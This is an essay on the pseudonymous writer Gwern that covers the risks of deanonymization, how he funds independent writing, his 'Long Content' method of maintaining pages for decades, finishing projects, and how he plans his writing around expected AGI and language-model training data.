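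A secret is more likely to get out as more people know it, and a writer can't reduce that risk by changing style. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people know who a writer is and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting it slip in any year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10% a year and 63% over ten years.

Gwern controls what he publishes, and he has released transcripts of both interviews but no recordings of his voice. The case of "Beff Jezos", a pseudonymous account that campaigned for faster technological progress, shows why that is sensible. In December 2023, Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* revealed who ran the account. The magazine first matched details that Jezos had given about himself to public facts about one man. It then had a forensic specialist compare recordings of Jezos with the man's talks, and the specialist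 found it 2,954,870 times more likely that the speaker was this man than anyone else. The man confirmed that he ran the account. Forbes argued that identifying him was in the public interest because of his growing influence, while Pirate Wires' *Thot Police* (2023), a furious commentary, objected that Forbes had published his legal name against his wishes.

Taken at face value, the voice comparison gave about 21.5 bits of identifying information. Picking one person out of the whole world takes 33 bits, and with only 21.5, nearly 2,800 people would match equally well by chance. The voice confirmed a suspicion that the man's own posts had raised. A writer can deny an investigator that confirmation by releasing no audio. Published recordings can't be taken back when software gets better at comparing voices.

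### Rewriting, refusals and restraint

A writer could have a language model rewrite everything in a bland style before publishing. Dynomight expects this to work fairly well if done carefully, but finds the idea sad, because it would ruin pseudonymous writing for people who use it to be more honest and more themselves. Rewriting makes sense for an employee posting an anonymous review of a former workplace, since nobody reads those reviews for the prose, and Piper expects companies to be able to trace them within a year or two. It is a bad choice for an essayist, whose readers do care about the prose. It also wouldn't remove identifying details such as the conference, the city or the hobby.

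Safeguards from AI companies and websites help only a little. Companies can train their models to refuse to identify people, and websites can make it harder to download users' posts in bulk. But Lermen points out that each step in identifying a writer can look like ordinary summarising or ranking, and that people can remove the safeguards from openly available models. Download limits also don't suit an essayist with a public website, who wants strangers, and perhaps language models, to read all of it.

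The remaining option is to reveal fewer identifying details, which is a smaller sacrifice for a writer than any change of style. Our blogger can discuss the talk without naming the conference, leave out the trams, and keep her voice off podcasts. Before publishing a new detail, she should also consider it together with what she has already published, since one that seems harmless may narrow the possible authors from 500 people to five.

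## Paying for independent work and writing essays that last

A pseudonym costs almost nothing, but someone who reads all day still needs money for food and rent. In 2024 Branwen received $900 to $1,000 a month in reader donations through Patreon and covered the rest of his expenses with savings from his early Bitcoin.

### Income, savings and runway

The famous figure of $12,000 a year comes from Patel, who multiplied Gwern's monthly donations by 12 and concluded that Gwern must be living on less than that. But Gwern could have been spending more if he also drew on savings. He didn't correct Patel, and he described cooking his own food, rarely travelling and going without health insurance, so the true figure was probably low. He never gave one, though, so a writer who budgets $12,000 a year on his example is relying on Patel's guess.

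A more useful number is runway, which is how long savings last at a given gap between spending and income. Take two invented writers who each have $100,000 saved and $12,000 a year coming in:

| Yearly spending | Taken from savings each year | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $6,000 | 16.7 years |
| $60,000 | $48,000 | 2.1 years |

The second writer spends a little over three times as much but runs out of money in an eighth of the time. This is why Gwern was reluctant to move to San Francisco. He called himself a miser at heart and hated to think how many months of writing he would give up for each month there. For the writers in the table, it would be eight months. But the first writer, though frugal, depends heavily on donors. If they all stopped giving, her savings would last 5.6 years instead of 16.7.

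The website is cheap to run. Branwen paid $144 for hosting in 2017 and about $50 a month from 2020, when he moved to a bigger server that also held large datasets.

Gwern warned other writers against imitating him because they could copy his cooking, but not his Bitcoin or his luck in having had no emergencies. He also said the arrangement couldn't last forever. After the interview, Patel persuaded him to set up a donation page, and the episode ended with an appeal for donations. Gwern received a six-figure sum over the next few years, along with many offers of short-term housing, and from May 2025 he spent much more time in the San Francisco Bay Area.

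Gwern had previously been too proud to ask for money often, but asking worked far better than he had expected. By then he had been publishing essays for 14 years, and a popular podcaster asked on his behalf, so a beginner with a donation page is unlikely to do as well.

Most writers who are paid by their readers sell something regular, such as a newsletter. Gwern dislikes writing regular updates, and he struggled to think of rewards for donors that didn't involve a paywall. His site works more like a wiki, where pages change a little at a time, and he says in the *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview* that nobody has found a good way for readers to follow such changes. He also argues in *Why So Few Matt Levines?* that most fields move too slowly, or are too ambiguous, to support a newsletter like Levine's popular one on finance. Donations suit pages that take years to write, because donors don't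 expect an instalment every week.

Money doesn't automatically lead to more writing, though. Gwern says he read for eight to ten hours a day through the 2010s, when he had little else he needed or wanted to do. By late 2025, programming, travel and meeting people had substantially reduced his reading time, and coaching at Inkhaven took more of his writing time than he had expected.

### Working alone

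Gwern told Patel that someone writing alone can be arbitrarily wrong and turn into a "crazy loony" with one big theory. Having no colleagues he can convince is also hard on a writer. Gwern has often watched independent writers grow resentful because the internet stays wrong no matter how much they shout at it, and he thinks this bitterness ruins them.

Gwern advises writers to let an argument go after writing about it and move on to the next subject, because he says those who hold on to the anger are poisoning themselves. He doesn't tell them to avoid anger altogether, since it helps him write. When Patel asked for his most unusual successful work habit, he said that he gets more out of arguing with people online than almost any other writer does. Patel laughed, but Gwern was serious. There is always somebody to be angry with, and the anger gets him through the tedious work of writing up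 his ideas.

Arguing online probably does more for Gwern's motivation than for his accuracy, because an angry writer looks for flaws in someone else's argument and easily misses his own. Calmer exchanges seem to be a better check. A researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who had published statistics on Silk Road emailed Gwern to tell him he was quoting outdated figures. Gwern thanked him, but said he doubted that scams were as rare as the paper reported. The researcher went back to his database and found that it had missed a large number of them. Gwern got this help because his page on Silk Road was popular. A writer with few readers would have to look for critics.

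### How Long Content works

Long Content is Gwern's name for pages that he maintains and improves over decades and that gain value with time. He contrasts them with blog posts, which a few people read one day and nobody reads again.

His page on dual n-back, a memory exercise, shows how this works. In 2008 he read in *Wired* that the exercise raised IQ, which would be remarkable if true. It took half an hour a day, so he wanted to know whether it was worth doing, but he expected psychologists to need years to find out. He started a list of questions and answers and added studies as they appeared. Later he learned meta-analysis so he could combine the studies' results, and then used the same technique for a page about iodine.

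Branwen writes mainly for his future self, "who is intelligent and interested, but has forgotten", so he records his reasons as well as his conclusions. He finds subjects by noticing when he is annoyed that no good page about something exists, or when he has explained the same thing three times.

He also tries to avoid starting, which is the painful part, by keeping permanent drafts and putting them straight on the website. He labels each page as notes, a draft, in progress or finished, and adds his confidence in it, on a scale from "certain" to "impossible". Often he doesn't know that a page is finished until he notices, ten years later, that he has stopped changing it.

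Meanwhile he collects examples until they suggest a thesis. But somebody who collects matching examples for years may find a pattern even if none exists. At least once, Gwern has concluded that a resemblance was a coincidence, after gathering cases of what he called "unsorting", which he thought might be a single idea behind several statistical methods. He published that conclusion, though he admits it makes for a strange essay.

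Gwern adds predictions that readers can check later, so that a page improves with age. Even a short, cynical essay about a politician would count as Long Content if its author recorded some predictions and came back 20 years later to see how they turned out.

To keep his pages from disappearing, Gwern writes in plain text files, which people can read without special software, and turns them into simple web pages that don't rely on a database. He keeps every past version and saves copies of the pages he links to. He also keeps the source files readable because, as he explains in *Manual of Style*, an author who can't easily read them won't enjoy improving them.

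In the replies to Rauno's forum thread *What are the best blogs that follow the Long Content philosophy?*, one reader objected that most projects people hold back until they are ready never appear, so it is better to release them and let others finish them. Another reader answered that Gwern does this by keeping permanent public drafts. That seems right, but it only helps writers who can bear to let strangers see unfinished work.

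Gwern has since argued for less polishing. In *Top-k Reading*, Gwern (2026) imagines a reader who has time only for an author's best few pieces. If she reads the best five out of 50, improving the 25th does nothing for her, and a new essay matters only if it makes the top five. The more varied a writer's work, the better it is to write more instead of polishing.

### Three projects

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* grew over many years. It is about how a slow, crude process corrects a faster, cleverer one. A company's managers can plan in great detail, for example, but bankruptcy eventually eliminates companies whose plans don't work. The first versions were about why companies don't evolve as animals do. As Gwern read more research on AI systems that learn how to learn, he added a section on them. Then he realised that pain might be another case. People can reason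 about what is good for their bodies, but they can also talk themselves into bad decisions, and pain is hard to reason away.

Gwern wrote *The Melancholy of Subculture Society* more or less in one go. He had been reading about tennis professionals, video games and online communities when it struck him that the internet lets people find a small group where they matter, while cutting them off from everyone else. He thought this was beautiful and sad. He has since added links, quotations and examples, but says he has changed nothing important.

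The third project failed. Gwern tried to read everything written in English about the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* to understand how it came to be the way it is. He burned out before he found an answer. Years later he came across one by chance, but no longer cared enough to write it up. He told Patel that the work had been "basically a complete waste".

This is awkward for Long Content, because Branwen uses the *Evangelion* notes as one of his main examples of it. He predicted there that he would finish by 2020. Permanent drafts make it easy to continue a project, but they also remove the deadline that might have made him stop. The *Backstop* essay was already useful in its early versions, which were only about companies, but the value of the *Evangelion* research depended on finding an answer at the end, so it was much riskier to spend years on.

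### Finishing things

Gwern thinks he produces more than many cleverer people because he finishes what he starts. He told the audience at Inkhaven that five or six people had announced experiments with small doses of LSD to prove him wrong, and that he never heard from them again.

In the *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, he explains this with a model that the physicist William Shockley used for scientific papers. A scientist has to have an idea, run the experiment, analyse the results, write them up, submit the paper and get it published. If she fails at any stage, she has nothing. Gwern says that a scientist who completes each stage 60% of the time might publish ten papers while one who manages 50% publishes one.

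Small advantages do multiply in this way, but he overstates the effect. With six stages, the first scientist publishes 0.6⁶ of her ideas, or 4.7%, and the second publishes 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, so the first publishes about three times as large a share. A tenfold gap would require about 13 stages, or the better scientist would have to complete each of the six about 73% of the time. She could also start with more than three times as many ideas, and people who finish more may well start more too.

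The same arithmetic supports Gwern's habit of putting drafts straight on his site, which removes the last two stages. Someone who completes each stage half the time produces four times as much with four stages as with six. That is a bigger gain than raising the completion rate at all six stages from 50% to 60%. The drawback is that nobody reviews the work before it appears.

### Planning for decades with AGI expected in 2028

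Gwern told Patel in 2024 that 2028, a date he took from Anthropic, seemed a good one to plan around for the arrival of AGI. If AGI arrives then, it seems odd to keep working on essays that might not be ready until 2040.

Branwen's older answer is that he is hedging. He advises people to "think Less Wrong and act Long Now". LessWrong is a forum where many people expect AI to transform the world, and the Long Now Foundation is building a clock to run for 10,000 years. He reasons that if the transformation comes by about 2050 and goes well, much of his writing will be pointless but he will enjoy the benefits, and if it never comes or disappoints, he will still have the writing.

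This made good sense around 2010, when he expected AGI well after 2050 and a page that took ten years to mature would still have decades of use. He now expects AGI in 2028, which might leave such a page no time to be useful, and the hedge helps only if that forecast is wrong.

In the interview he hedged in the other direction. He said that a writer who expects AGI soon can often just describe a project and wait for an AI to carry it out. Nobody completes many projects in three years anyway, so little is lost if the AI never arrives, and the writer can go back and do the work himself. Gwern tries to take on a project only if it passes at least one of three tests:

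- He would want to do it whatever AI could do, because he enjoys it.
- He is doing only the human part, such as a proposal, and can leave the rest to a later AI.
- He is writing down something that nobody has recorded, such as a preference or a judgement.

"The AI cannot eat ice cream for you", as he puts it, and it can't decide which flavour you like either.

The first test rules out little beyond drudgery. Gwern's poems and perfume reviews pass it, as do the hours he spends designing his website, which he cheerfully calls selfish. The other two tests change what Long Content should contain. Compiling published studies, as he did for dual n-back, looks like a poor use of ten years if an AI will soon do it in an afternoon. Recording predictions still makes sense, because a future AI can't make a 2024 prediction about 2030 without hindsight.

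### Writing for language models

Another reason for Gwern to write before AGI arrives is that language models learn from public text. In *You Should Write More Online*, he says he would pay to make sure his site was in their training data. He expects models to produce more and more of the text that later models learn from, so what people write now could affect everything that follows. He told Patel that anyone who isn't writing is "abdicating the future".

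He gave two examples of text having such an effect. Models sometimes include a wise old mentor called "Gwern" in what they write. Gwern also says later models treated Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, badly because he had published a disturbing conversation with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot. Both cases suggest that text about a well-known person can affect how models portray or treat that person, but they are much weaker evidence that an ordinary essay can change what a model values.

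The text also has to reach the training data. In forum comments from 2026, Gwern points out that Twitter tries hard to stop other companies from collecting its posts, so models learn little about people who mainly tweet. He adds that writers have to write about themselves, since models otherwise learn only about their projects. This advice is risky for a pseudonymous writer. Gwern lists a person's opinion of a film among the things that will be lost unless someone records them, and Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit accounts using little more than the films people discussed.

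Scott Alexander is sceptical about writing for AI in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* (2025). He is pleased when a chatbot sends people to one of his posts, but he expects AI to write equally good summaries within a few years. He also doubts that arguments will persuade models. If he wrote a good case for atheism, AI companies would probably still train their models to be neutral about religion. If they didn't, his essay would barely affect a model that averages thousands of years of writing on the subject. A model clever enough to work through the question itself wouldn't need his help. He sees no reason to expect a case between these in which writing for AI would work.

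This is a strong objection to writing essays on religion or politics for AI to read, but it is weaker against Gwern's third test. Only Gwern can say what he likes, so other text is unlikely to drown out his account, as the writing of millions of people could drown out one more essay about God. Companies also have less reason to train models to be neutral about one man's taste in essays. Kagan-Kans asks whether early influence will compound or fade as models improve, and quotes the alignment researcher Adam Scholl, who expects "an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence". Even if Scholl is right, models could still become more useful to Gwern personally, which is his more modest hope.

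They also disagree about whether success would be good. Gwern likes the idea that a future AI could recreate something of him from his writing, but it gives Alexander the creeps. Alexander hates AI imitations of his style, and he isn't sure he should influence how people live in the year 3000. He suggests that if future AIs do consult the dead, a short list of moral opinions might serve as well as a career of writing.

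### Could a model write Gwern's essays?

In the 2024 interview, Gwern said that many projects would be useful for two or three years at best before an AI could do them. Patel asked whether that applied to a Gwern-quality essay. Gwern hesitated, then said that writing one might not even require AGI, because many of his future essays were already mostly present in his existing writing, and a system that could draw on all of it would only need to extract them.

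Two years later, models could do part of this. In his later notes on the *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, Gwern writes that Claude Opus 4.6 can turn a two-sentence prompt into a decent essay. His example is about how science fiction can age well when the real science in it may turn out to be false. He concludes that good ideas are increasingly the scarce thing, and that most people, and the models of the time, couldn't come up with those two sentences.

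Gwern wrote in 2026 that if someone asks Sol or Fable, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to "write like gwern", the result is nothing like him. His *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists a 2026 post with a similar conclusion about models imitating Scott Alexander. But Gwern had predicted a system that used his entire body of work, and a one-line request is a poor test of that. He has been working towards something like this. He explains in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* that his style manual is partly an experiment in whether a model can read a writer's work and extract instructions for imitating it.

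The period his guess covers also doesn't end until August 2027. In the meantime, he allows AI text on his site if a person has polished it thoroughly and labelled it. The *‘newest links’ tag* includes a 2026 piece on whether cleaning subway walls can be vandalism, with the model Astra as first author.
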